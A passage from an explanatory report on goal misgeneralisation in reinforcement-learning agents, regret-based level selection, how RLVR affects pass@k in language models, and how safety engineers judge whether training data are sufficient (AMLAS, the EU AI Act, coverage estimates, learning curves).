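The same arithmetic gives a share of distinguishing levels that would rule out the proxy. If a share α of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that loses more than C in each of them loses more than α · C on average in training. If C is 0.5 and the tolerance is 2%, such a policy is no longer near-optimal once α reaches 4%.

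To see what happens in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three worlds on a 13-by-13 grid, modelled on earlier ones by Langosco and colleagues. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches either. In the third, the mouse collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Training levels mostly have 3 keys and 10 chests, so gathering every key is sensible. In distinguishing levels the numbers are reversed, and it wastes time. (In the original version of this game, the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys shown in its own inventory display.)

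The researchers trained agents with domain randomisation, the standard method, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. The table gives the approximate share at which the agents learned the true goal.

| Game | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Go right | 2% was enough; smaller shares not tested | Langosco and colleagues |
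| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels and competently pursued the proxy in levels that distinguished it from the intended goal, so they had not simply failed to learn the game.

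None of these figures is a safe minimum for another system. The 1% for the dish depends on how the researchers encoded the maze for the agent. They used a stack of grids, with six identical grids marking the dish and one marking the cheese. The extra copies made the agent much more likely to chase the dish. When only one grid marked the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. The share needed therefore depends on how conspicuous the proxy is, as well as on how often it fails.

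The outcome also depends on how long the agents train. In the dish world, agents with only 0.1% distinguishing levels still went for the dish after 200 million steps, but gradually stopped as training continued. This fits the theorem, since longer training should reduce ε. At lower shares, longer training helped less, and even 1.5 billion steps were not enough to stop agents from going for the dish.

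Stopping training early can leave an agent with a proxy goal even when levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are common. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* reports experiments in a simpler version of the cheese game, with no inner walls. In one setting, the cheese was in a random place in 60% of episodes and in the top left corner in the rest. The agent first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Next it learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Only later did it learn to go straight to the cheese. It spent long periods on each policy and switched quickly between them, so an engineer who saw the return level off could have stopped training while the agent was still heading for the corner.

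### Searching for levels where the agent does badly

If distinguishing levels are too rare, a program can look for more of them, even if nobody knows what the proxy goal is. The levels it needs are those where the agent does much worse than it could. This shortfall is the regret:

regret = best possible return in the level − the agent's return in the level

A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, but high regret when the cheese is elsewhere within reach.

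Low return is a much worse guide than regret for choosing training levels, because some levels are impossible. If walls surround the cheese, every policy earns zero, so the regret is also zero and the agent can learn nothing from the level. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected levels by low return in the cheese-in-the-corner game, about 80% of the selected levels were unsolvable for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

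In regret-based training, a program called the adversary chooses levels to maximise the agent's regret while the agent learns to reduce it. The ideal result is a minimax regret policy, which has the smallest possible regret against the worst choice of levels. By Theorem 2, a policy within ε of this ideal is also within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of the available levels. In these games the agent sees the whole maze, so a single policy can be best in every level and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A near-ideal policy therefore has a regret of at most ε on the mixture the adversary chooses, and no more than ε on any other. This limit holds however rare the distinguishing levels were in the original mixture.

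The guarantee requires an adversary that can find the worst levels, and real adversaries are limited. Prioritised level replay, the simpler of the two methods the researchers tested, stores 4,096 levels. It repeatedly samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, keeps those with the highest estimates and trains the agent on them. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, a sample of 409,600 contains about 4,096 of them, in principle enough to fill the store. The agent would then meet them in training up to a hundred times as often as in the original mixture. As it learns to handle them, their regret falls and other levels replace them in the store.

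The more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels, for instance by moving a wall or the mouse's starting point. This way, it can turn one rare level with the cheese away from the corner into many.

In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based variant learned the true goal with 1% distinguishing levels, where ordinary training failed. The best results came from ACCEL when a separate program calculated the best possible return exactly. This combination was robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to 1 in 100,000.

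When distinguishing levels were very rare, weaker variants failed because the adversary seldom found one to keep, and when there were none, it had nothing to amplify. ACCEL could overcome even this if its edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, but then the designers had in effect given it a way to create the missing levels. Some agents also went to the cheese in most positions but not in others.

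Poor estimates of regret caused a different failure. The practical version estimated regret using the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level, instead of the best possible return. In keys and chests, distinguishing levels have few chests, so the agent seldom did well in them by luck. Its best past return was therefore low, which made its regret appear small, and the adversary passed over those levels. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

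The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in rare situations. For the driving agent, a simulator would have to be able to generate stopped school buses, and the reward would have to favour stopping behind them. If the designers left school buses out of the reward, driving past one would produce no regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may well be wrong in such cases.

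### When the agent never tries the better action

An agent that has never done well in a situation has no record that doing well is possible, which explains both why the regret estimate is faulty and why the simulated driver never stopped behind a school bus.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Turning left gives an immediate reward of 1. Turning right leads to two more junctions, and turning right at both gives a reward of 10. A wrong turn at either gives no reward. The best plan is to turn right every time.

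An untrained agent turns at random. Once it has gone right at the fork, it completes the path a quarter of the time, so going right earns an average reward of 2.5, compared with 1 for going left. With enough attempts, the agent would learn this. But only one attempt in eight completes the path, and in a batch of eight attempts there is a 34% chance that none does. Going right then appears worthless, and training makes it less likely. If a few unlucky batches reduce the probability of going right at the fork to 1%, the agent completes the path in only one attempt in 400. Meanwhile, every left turn earns a reward of 1, which reinforces going left.

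A longer path is harder still. Let p be the probability of turning right at the fork, q the probability of turning right at each later junction, and k the number of later junctions. The average return is

(1 − p) · 1 + p · 10 · qᵏ

With five later junctions and random turns, going right is worth 10/32, or about 0.31. Turning left is now better for an agent that turns at random later, so training would push it left even with unlimited attempts. An agent that always turns left and would turn at random afterwards is at a local optimum in the strict sense, because a slightly higher p lowers its return and a slightly different q changes nothing, since the agent never reaches the later junctions.

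The agent's preference at the fork reverses only when q exceeds about 0.63, since 10 · 0.63⁵ is roughly 1. Designers can raise q above this by starting some episodes at the last junction, where a random turn leads to the reward half the time, then moving the start back one junction at a time. They could also show the agent a few completed paths or give it a bonus for reaching new places. Running more episodes from the fork under the same policy would mostly produce more left turns.

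### Language models and the loss of variety

Language models that learn from reward face a similar problem. In one common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a mathematics or programming problem several times. A program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model before this training is called the base model.

If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts has only a 0.8% chance of including a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when every attempt at a problem fails, training has no correct reasoning to reinforce, even though these are the problems where the model most needs a new approach.

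Training can also make existing solutions rarer. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then for one problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 40% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Reward training raises the success rate on A to 90% but eliminates the unusual approach that solved B. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 21% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A, so the average falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

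Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. This happened in several families of models, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of problems solved in a single attempt rose, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models, and that training had only made it easier to obtain.

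Within two months, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argued in reply that pass@k gives credit for correct answers reached by bad reasoning, and that a base model given hundreds of attempts has many chances to get the answer right by luck. When the researchers counted only attempts where both the answer and the reasoning were correct, reward training helped at every k.

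Yue and colleagues had already checked whether lucky guesses explained the base model's advantage. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found the same advantage in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Lucky answers may therefore exaggerate the base model's advantage in mathematics, but they don't explain all of it.

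Another challenge came from ProRL, a 2025 method that trains for more steps on a wider range of tasks and periodically resets the reference model that limits how far training can drift. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL's developers reported lasting gains in what the model could solve on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks, with plateaus on others. The survey attributes many of the conflicting results to differences in how well the base model already suited the task.

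Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a base model to be unable to find a solution. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would eventually produce any proof. Yue and colleagues concede this, but rely on the fact that their base models succeeded within a realistic number of attempts. A solution that appears once in a billion attempts is out of reach in practice, so training that makes it common adds something useful.

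*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives direct evidence that reward training makes a model gain solutions to some problems and lose solutions to others. The researchers tracked individual problems through ordinary training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. The researchers then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's. Training only on problems the model already solved more often could reduce pass@256.

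Problems without a single successful attempt can still help, because training can make the wrong attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds a method on this idea and compares it with GRPO, a widely used form of reward training. GRPO had the best pass@1 but fell below the base model at 512 attempts on both mathematics tests. The new method stayed above the base model, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts.

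Smaller experiments from November 2026 also disagree. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, describes a base model that solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts. After reward training it solved 19, but none of the ten that the base model had failed to solve. The team therefore cancelled a longer run, although 30 problems is a small sample and they had not tried a recipe like ProRL's. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that the success rate of a model with about a billion parameters rose slightly within 256 attempts, from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still interpret the training as making existing knowledge easier to use, since the base model could already solve nearly everything.

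The claim that reward training can never go beyond the base model is therefore too strong. Standard recipes often lose solutions that the base model found only occasionally, but changing the recipe can prevent some of the loss. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a method for protecting such solutions on one family of models and two mathematics tests. Most of the method's advantage came from keeping solutions that ordinary training would have lost. The average score on first attempts did not show this, so the paper recommends also reporting which problems the base model could solve but the trained model cannot.

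## Deciding which situations the data must contain

Regret-based training can only find levels that the game can generate. Someone still has to decide that a driving simulator needs school buses, or that engineers should film during term time, when the buses run. Anyone judging data sufficiency (whether the data are numerous and varied enough for training to produce the intended behaviour) also has to start by listing the situations the data should contain, because they can only find gaps by comparing the data with that list.

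### The operating domain

The list of situations starts from the operating domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a car, these might be the country, the types of road, the top speed, the weather and the hours of the day. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside its operating domain, so the developers don't need training images of it. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, and if only a few training images show it, the model may not learn it. Collecting more images is the obvious remedy for the rare sign, but not for signs that a model misses because of its training settings, which Hodge and colleagues put in a separate category.

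Developers then divide the domain into situations, usually by listing the features that vary and the values each can take. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists six features for a road-sign detector: rain, fog, the angle of glare, the general light level, how much of the sign is hidden and how damaged it is. For the school bus, the list would include whether the bus is moving, parked or stopping for children, which way it faces, whether any children are in view and what the other cars are doing. The other cars should not affect whether the model stops for the bus, but they belong on the list because the model could use them as a shortcut.

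The designers also have to state the intended behaviour in each situation, clearly enough that two people would label the same scene the same way. This can expose questions nobody had settled, such as whether the car must stop for a bus on the far side of a divided road. The law on this varies from place to place.

In a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) turns "recognise stop signs" into a precise requirement to detect any stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of video frames once the sign is within 80 metres. The requirement is based on an analysis of how many missed signs are tolerable per 1,000 miles, how many frames the car needs before it can act and how much distance it needs to brake.

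### Looking for distinguishing examples

Some situations matter more than others for ruling out a shortcut. Enni and Assent propose that developers write down, before training, which features of the examples are relevant to the task and which are not. Every irrelevant feature is a possible shortcut. For each one, developers can ask what simple rule based on it would fit the data and where that rule would fail.

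Suppose every school bus in the data collected so far has stopped on the car's own side of the road, in daylight, with a child in view. At least five simple rules then fit all or nearly all of the data.

| Simple rule | Training scenes it gets right | Where it fails | Scenes to collect, and the right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do as the cars ahead do | 99.9% | Other cars pass a bus that has stopped for children | More such scenes, in different places: stop |
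| The same, but stop for any school bus | 100% | The bus is moving with the traffic or parked empty | Moving and parked buses: drive on |
| The same, but stop if a child is visible beside a bus | 100% | The bus hides the children | Stopped buses with no child in view: stop |
| The same, but stop for a bus on the car's own side | 100% | The bus has stopped on the other side of an undivided road | Stopped buses facing the car: stop |
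| The same, but stop for a bus in daylight | 100% | It is a dark winter morning | Stopped buses before sunrise: stop |

Only the first rule makes errors in training, so more scenes like the existing ones would provide evidence against that rule but not against the other four. The scenes with moving and parked buses are easy to overlook because nothing dangerous happens in them, but without them the car may brake for every school bus.

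Counting can reveal cases that nobody has thought of. The engineers take one feature and count how often each of its values occurs with each right decision. In 10,000 scenes, they might find 2,990 where the cars ahead stopped and stopping was right, 7,000 where they drove on and driving on was right, and ten bus scenes where they drove on and stopping was right. None of the scenes has the cars ahead stopping when driving on was right. This happens on real roads, for example when cars in the next lane are queuing to turn off, and a model that copies other cars would stop beside them for no reason.

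New scenes can introduce a new shortcut. If the engineers film all their stopped buses on one test track, the model can learn to stop whenever it sees the track. Filming the same bus at the same spot, sometimes stopped for children and sometimes driving through, removes that clue.

The search covers only the rules that people think of, and people can be wrong about which features a model will use. Enni and Assent recall that developers expected a common type of image classifier to recognise objects by their shapes, until experiments revealed a bias towards texture.

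### Four criteria for the data

Safety engineers have more general criteria for deciding what the data must contain. The University of York's *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data* sets the objective that training data should sufficiently cover all operating scenarios in the defined environment. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) turn this objective into a procedure for producing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Its criteria for data are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Paterson and colleagues note that the method is mainly for conventional components, such as image classifiers, rather than language models.

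Data are relevant when they match the conditions in which the system will be used. Aerial pictures of roads are no use for training a car's camera, and a system for British hospitals needs X-rays from the types of machine those hospitals have. In Hawkins's example, the developers of a British car start with about 52,000 images from German roads and remove the signs that Britain does not use. The remaining data are relevant, but any British signs that German roads lack are still missing.

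Completeness requires the data to cover the variation in the operating domain. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, who wrote the practical guidance that goes with the York objective, call a set of animal pictures incomplete if the type of animal is inappropriately correlated with the background, which amounts to a shortcut. By this definition, the driving data are incomplete as long as the cars ahead nearly always do the right thing, however many scenes there are.

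Accuracy concerns the labels and measurements. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three retina specialists labelled eye scans first by majority vote and then by adjudication. The same model's error was 30% lower with the adjudicated labels.

Wrong labels do the most harm in rare situations. If 1 driving scene in 1,000 contains a stopped bus, and human drivers make the wrong decision in 1 scene in 1,000, the data contain as many wrong labels as bus scenes. It is worse when a driver passes a stopped bus because everyone else did, since that label supports the shortcut of copying other drivers.

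Balance concerns the proportions within the dataset. AMLAS cites DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure, which doctors would use for both sexes although 93.6% of its training data came from men. Equal numbers of examples for each right answer are not enough. Engineers could collect 5,000 scenes where the car should stop and 5,000 where it should drive on, and copying the cars ahead might still be right in almost all of them.

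Developers can also balance a dataset in ways that hide a gap. In Hawkins's example, the dataset must contain equal numbers of images of each road sign. Some warning signs for individual wild animals are scarce, so the developers merge them into one class and discard surplus images of speed limit signs. The merged class has enough images, but the model can no longer tell its signs apart. This is harmless only if the car should respond to all of them in the same way.

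Hawkins and colleagues accept that some gaps will remain, since it is impractical to collect scenes of young children crossing in front of fast cars. Developers must record and justify each gap. A separate team collects the data for final verification, looking for realistic ways to make the model fail, and hides the details of that data from the developers. Hawkins and colleagues write that even then, the data alone cannot guarantee that the model will meet its safety requirements.

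### Covering combinations of conditions

A dataset can contain examples of fog, darkness and half-hidden signs without containing an example of a half-hidden sign in fog after dark. To check that a dataset is complete, developers have to look at combinations of features, and each added feature multiplies the number of combinations.

AMLAS gives an example with 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, which make 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find, for instance, no picture of a 40 mph sign half hidden in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues say that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems, so developers should identify the gaps and explain why they are not a problem.

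In Hawkins's later example, three of the six features have four values and three have three, giving 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. With 43 types of sign, there are 74,304 combinations of sign and features. The developers have about 52,000 images and set aside a fifth of them for testing, so they can't have a training image of every sign in every combination. The requirement covers only "viable" combinations, which lowers the total. Even so, the only shortage Hawkins reports is in a single feature, heavy rain, and the developers fill that shortage with synthetic images.

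Ten conditions with four values each give

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations

Ten conditions with four possible values each produce 1,048,576 combinations. A dataset of 50,000 scenes can contain at most 4.8% of them, and an eleventh such condition would multiply the total by four. Quantities such as brightness have no natural set of values, so the developers must also choose where to divide them. Finer divisions add combinations, but broad ones can hide gaps in the data because a category such as "dark" might include both a lit street and an unlit lane.

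Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values from two different conditions to occur together at least once. Ten conditions with four values each form 45 pairs of conditions, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are only 720 combinations in total. Each scene contains 45 of these combinations, and a few dozen well-chosen scenes can contain them all.

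Pairwise coverage would expose the original gap in the driving data, because "bus stopped for children" and "cars ahead driving on" form a pair. It could miss a failure that occurs only when the sun is also low. Covering every set of three conditions would catch that, but it requires checking 7,680 combinations of values. A combination also counts as covered if it appears in a single scene, though a model may need many more scenes to learn it.

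A dataset with 719 of the 720 pairs has 99.9% pairwise coverage, but the missing pair could be an important one, such as the stopped bus with traffic driving past. Developers therefore need a list of the missing combinations so they can decide which ones matter. Ordinary driving is unlikely to supply the hardest combinations, such as AMLAS's example of a car using high beams on an icy road, in fog and rain, with another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. In Hawkins's example, domain experts suggest combinations that have been difficult for human drivers or earlier autonomous systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

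### Estimating what the list has missed

Even a long list will omit some situations. Engineers can use statistics to estimate how often the system will meet the omitted ones if they have a random sample of the situations it meets in use.

Suppose they sort 50,000 randomly sampled scenes into types and find 120 types that occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next scene is of a type they have not seen:

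types seen exactly once / number of observations = 120 / 50,000 = 0.0024

If 120 of the 50,000 scenes are the only example of their type, the chance that the next scene is of a type missing from the data is about 0.24%. We can estimate this by setting aside one of the 50,000 scenes at random and treating it as the next scene. Its type is missing from the other 49,999 only if it is one of the 120, and the chance of that is 120 in 50,000.

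Coverage, the share of the situations met in use that the data contain, is then about 99.76%. It can be this high even if the data contain only a few per cent of a million possible combinations, since most combinations almost never occur. Still, if a fleet meets 10,000 scenes a day, about 24 of them on average will be of types missing from the list. The estimate also has a sampling error. If another 60 types occurred exactly twice, the 95% margin would be about 0.06 percentage points either way, using a standard approximation.

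The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide the scenes. If "school bus" is a single type, the first stopped bus with hidden children will not count as new. If every scene is its own type, the estimate is 100%. A low estimate does not prove safety, because it does not show what the missing types are or how dangerous they might be.

The calculation assumes that the scenes are drawn independently and at random from the same mix of situations that the system will meet. Consecutive video frames are not independent. A bus that stops for 20 seconds in front of a camera recording 30 frames a second produces 600 nearly identical frames. If the engineers count frames, a type they met once appears to have occurred 600 times and drops out of the numerator, which makes the estimate too low. They should count separate encounters.

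Deliberately collecting rare scenes also breaks the assumption, because it changes the proportions of scenes in the data. Engineers should look for stopped buses, but they need to keep the original random sample separate and calculate the estimate from that.

A change of place or season is harder to correct for. Hodge and colleagues describe covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes while the right answer for each input stays the same, as when developers train a model on daytime images and use it at night. Scenes filmed in July, when schools are closed, might include no stopped school buses. An estimate based on those scenes could be accurate for the rest of July and badly wrong in September. Engineers could not detect this from the July counts, so they need a sample from every place and season in the operating domain, with a separate estimate for each.

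### What laws and standards require

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop high-risk AI systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training and testing data to be relevant to the intended purpose, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and error-free as possible. These terms largely match the York criteria. Developers must also assess how much data they need, identify gaps that prevent compliance, and consider the place and setting where people will use the system. The article sets no required number of examples and provides no test for whether data are "sufficiently" representative.

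These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites the slow preparation of technical standards as one reason for the amendment.

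By October 2026, only one of the official standards supporting the EU AI Act had appeared, the one on quality management. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, outlines an early draft of the standard on datasets. The draft has chapters on planning, raw data, labelling, maintenance and keeping test data independent.

Article 10 will not apply directly to the driving model, even in 2028. AI used as a safety component in an approved type of vehicle can count as high-risk, but the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains that only certain provisions of the Act apply to it directly. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not include Article 10 among them. Article 10's requirements would apply to cars only through vehicle law.

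Carmakers have their own specification, ISO/PAS 8800, which the international standards body ISO published in December 2024 (ISO, 2024). According to Hawkins, it requires developers to analyse how shortcomings in a dataset could make the vehicle unsafe, specify countermeasures and trace each data requirement to a safety requirement. Hawkins lists no minimum number of examples among the dataset requirements. The 95% and 80 metres in the stop-sign example are performance requirements for the detector, and they come from the safety analysis of that particular car.

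Developers of medical devices, like developers of cars, have to choose the number of examples themselves and justify it. In 2021, the American, Canadian and British medical device regulators published ten principles for machine learning, which call for data that represent the intended patients in a sample of adequate size but do not specify that size. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds advice on using AMLAS in healthcare but does not set rules for approving devices.

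## Estimating how many examples are needed

Once engineers have listed the situations, they have to decide how many examples of each to collect. The earlier threshold of about 55 bus scenes is only the point where a Bayesian learner would start to favour the intended rule over the shortcut. Engineers usually want more than that, such as an error rate of at most 2% on new bus scenes. A formula can give them a first estimate before they collect any data, but that estimate is usually far too large to use. They can get better estimates by training models on different amounts of data, but they need a fair number of rare examples to do this.

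### Worst-case bounds

Learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, provides guarantees that hold for any task. Suppose training picks one rule from a set of H possible rules, and the bus scenes in the training data are a random sample of those the car will meet. A rule with an error rate above ε gets a random scene right with a probability below 1 − ε. It therefore gets n scenes right with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−ε·n). Even if all H rules were that bad, the chance that at least one of them fitted every scene would be at most H · e^(−ε·n). To keep this chance below δ, the engineers need at least

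n = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

scenes. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits them all then has an error rate of at most ε.

Let ε be 2% and δ be 5%. If training chooses among 1,000 rules, about 500 bus scenes are enough. But a small neural network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million, so the formula gives about 1.1 billion bus scenes. If the bus appears in 1 scene in 1,000, the engineers must collect about 1.1 trillion scenes in total. A fleet recording 10,000 scenes a day would take about 300,000 years.

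The number is so large because the guarantee covers every network that fits the data, including ones that ordinary training may never produce, like Guan's, with a narrow spike at each training point. More refined bounds measure complexity in other ways. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Lucas, Acuna and colleagues, 2022) says that theoretical results of this kind are usually tight only in the limit of very large datasets, if at all. An old rule of thumb, ten examples per parameter, would give 10 million for the same network. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Kruzel and Klein, 2026) describes that rule as generally insufficient for modern deep networks.

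### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how error falls as developers add training examples. To draw one for the school bus, the engineers set aside a fixed test set of bus scenes. They train the same network from scratch on growing random subsets of the remaining data, and measure its error on the test set each time. They then fit a formula such as

error = a · n^(−b) + c

where n is the number of bus scenes in the subset, a sets the scale and b determines how quickly the error falls. The floor, c, is the error that remains however many scenes of the same kind they add. It may come from wrong labels, from scenes where a lorry hides the bus, or from a model that cannot represent the right rule.

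Each group of situations needs its own curve, because the overall average would hide the errors on bus scenes.

Suppose the error on bus scenes is 20% with 100 of them in the training data and 14% with 200, and the engineers need to reduce it to 2%. If the error has no floor, each doubling of the number of scenes multiplies it by 0.7, which makes b about 0.515. Reducing the error from 20% to 2% then takes 100 · 10^(1/0.515), or about 8,800 bus scenes. If the floor is 1.5%, only the part of the error above it can shrink. That part fell from 18.5 points to 12.5 and has to reach 0.5, which takes about 59,000 scenes. The table also gives two other cases.

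| Assumed floor | Predicted error with 400 bus scenes | Predicted error with 3,200 | Bus scenes for a 2% error | Total scenes at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8% | 3.4% | 8,800 | 8.8 million |
| 1% | 9.9% | 3.8% | 22,000 | 22 million |
| 1.5% | 9.9% | 4.1% | 59,000 | 59 million |
| 2.5% | 10.1% | 4.6% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

All four curves pass exactly through both measurements, because two points can't determine the formula's three unknowns. A third measurement at 400 training scenes would hardly help, because the predictions there differ by less than 0.3 percentage points. The engineers would need more than 50,000 bus scenes in the test set to reduce the standard error to half that difference. At 3,200 training scenes, the curves are 1.3 points apart, and about 1,000 test scenes would be enough.

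The measurements are also uncertain. With 500 bus scenes in the test set, a measured error of 14% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If the second measurement had been 12.5%, the estimate from the curve with no floor would be 3,000 scenes instead of 8,800, and at 15.5% it would be 52,000.

The last column assumes that the engineers keep recording at random, so the number of ordinary scenes grows in proportion to the number of bus scenes. Filming buses deliberately would be much cheaper, but it would raise the share of buses in the data, and the old curve might no longer apply.

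### Why error often falls so slowly

One explanation for the shape of these curves is that some situations are much rarer than others. If a model handles a type of scene correctly only after it has been trained on an example of it, its error is the chance that the next scene is of a new type. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) shows that if there are K equally common types, the error after D examples is e^(−D/K). With 1,000 types, reducing the error from 20% to 2% means going from about 1,600 examples to 3,900, less than two and a half times as many.

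Real situations are rarely equally common. If their frequencies follow Zipf's law, with a few common types and a long tail of rare ones, the curve in the paper is a power law, like the formula above with no floor. With b equal to 0.5, the same improvement takes a hundred times as much data. The common types appear early in training, so most later examples are of kinds the model already handles.

### How far off the extrapolations have been

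According to Lucas and colleagues, Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that power laws described well how error changes with dataset size across image, language and audio tasks. A curve that fits existing measurements can still be a poor guide to how much more data to collect. Lucas and colleagues tested this on image classification, object detection and segmentation (labelling each part of an image). They usually started with 10% of a dataset, fitted a curve to the results from small subsets, and calculated how much data would reach a target score. They then compared this estimate with the amount actually needed.

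Power laws usually underestimated how much data was needed. With a single round of collection and the least favourable target, relying on a power law meant collecting only 43% to 58% of the necessary data on five of the six tasks. Starting with more data made the predicted scores much more accurate, but small errors in the score still led to large errors in the estimated number of images. On the ImageNet image collection, reaching 67% accuracy took about 900,000 images. Curves fitted to results from up to 600,000 images predicted the accuracy to within 1 to 6%, but their estimates of the number of images needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

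The curve that predicts scores best may be a bad choice for planning how much data to collect. An arctangent curve fitted to 10% of ImageNet had the smallest prediction error of the four tested, but it would have led the developers to collect about 4.5 million images in the first round. The curve flattens out early, so slightly underestimating the final accuracy greatly increases the estimated number of images needed to reach the target.

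Lucas and colleagues recommend collecting data in up to five rounds and refitting the curve after each. They also aim slightly above the real target, by a margin calibrated on an earlier dataset. With both measures, three of the four types of curve led to collecting between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum amount of data. Using the margin with only a single round is risky, and on one driving task it led to collecting more than 24 times the necessary amount.

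Engineers with 200 school bus scenes should therefore treat 8,800 as provisional. They could collect another thousand or so and fit the curve again. Even this plan may be optimistic, because the main experiments used average scores over whole datasets, which are easier to measure than the error on one rare group.

Kruzel and Klein ran a more recent test on six datasets of readings from phones and body-worn sensors. They trained a model to recognise what a person was doing or where they carried the phone. They used ten amounts of training data, from 35,000 to 350,000 samples, and fitted the formula accuracy = a · ln n + b. They then compared curves fitted to only the first few amounts with one fitted to the full range.

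With two amounts, the average difference was under 0.5% on one dataset and 43% on another. On the second dataset, which recorded where people carried their phones, the difference fell below 2% only when nine of the ten amounts were used. The curve from the first two amounts gives an accuracy above 100% at the largest size. The largest amount was only five times the second, whereas the bus example extrapolates from 200 scenes to 8,800, a factor of 44.

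*How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) studied chest X-ray models built on a foundation model, a large model already trained on broad data. It fitted power laws to a score for how well each model ranked images with a condition above images without it. The slope of the fitted curve at about 50 examples correlated strongly with the level at which the score eventually settled. This helps a hospital see which conditions will be hard to detect, but the correlation does not establish how many images a particular target requires.

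All these methods assume that more data steadily reduces error, by smaller and smaller amounts. An earlier database of learning curves had suggested that most curves behave this way. Its successor, *LCDB 1.1* (2025), calls that conclusion premature. It measures the curves at more closely spaced training-set sizes and finds more cases where error rises with extra data or where the improvement speeds up. Putting the input features on a common scale reduces some of these irregularities.

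### Sample-size formulas from medicine

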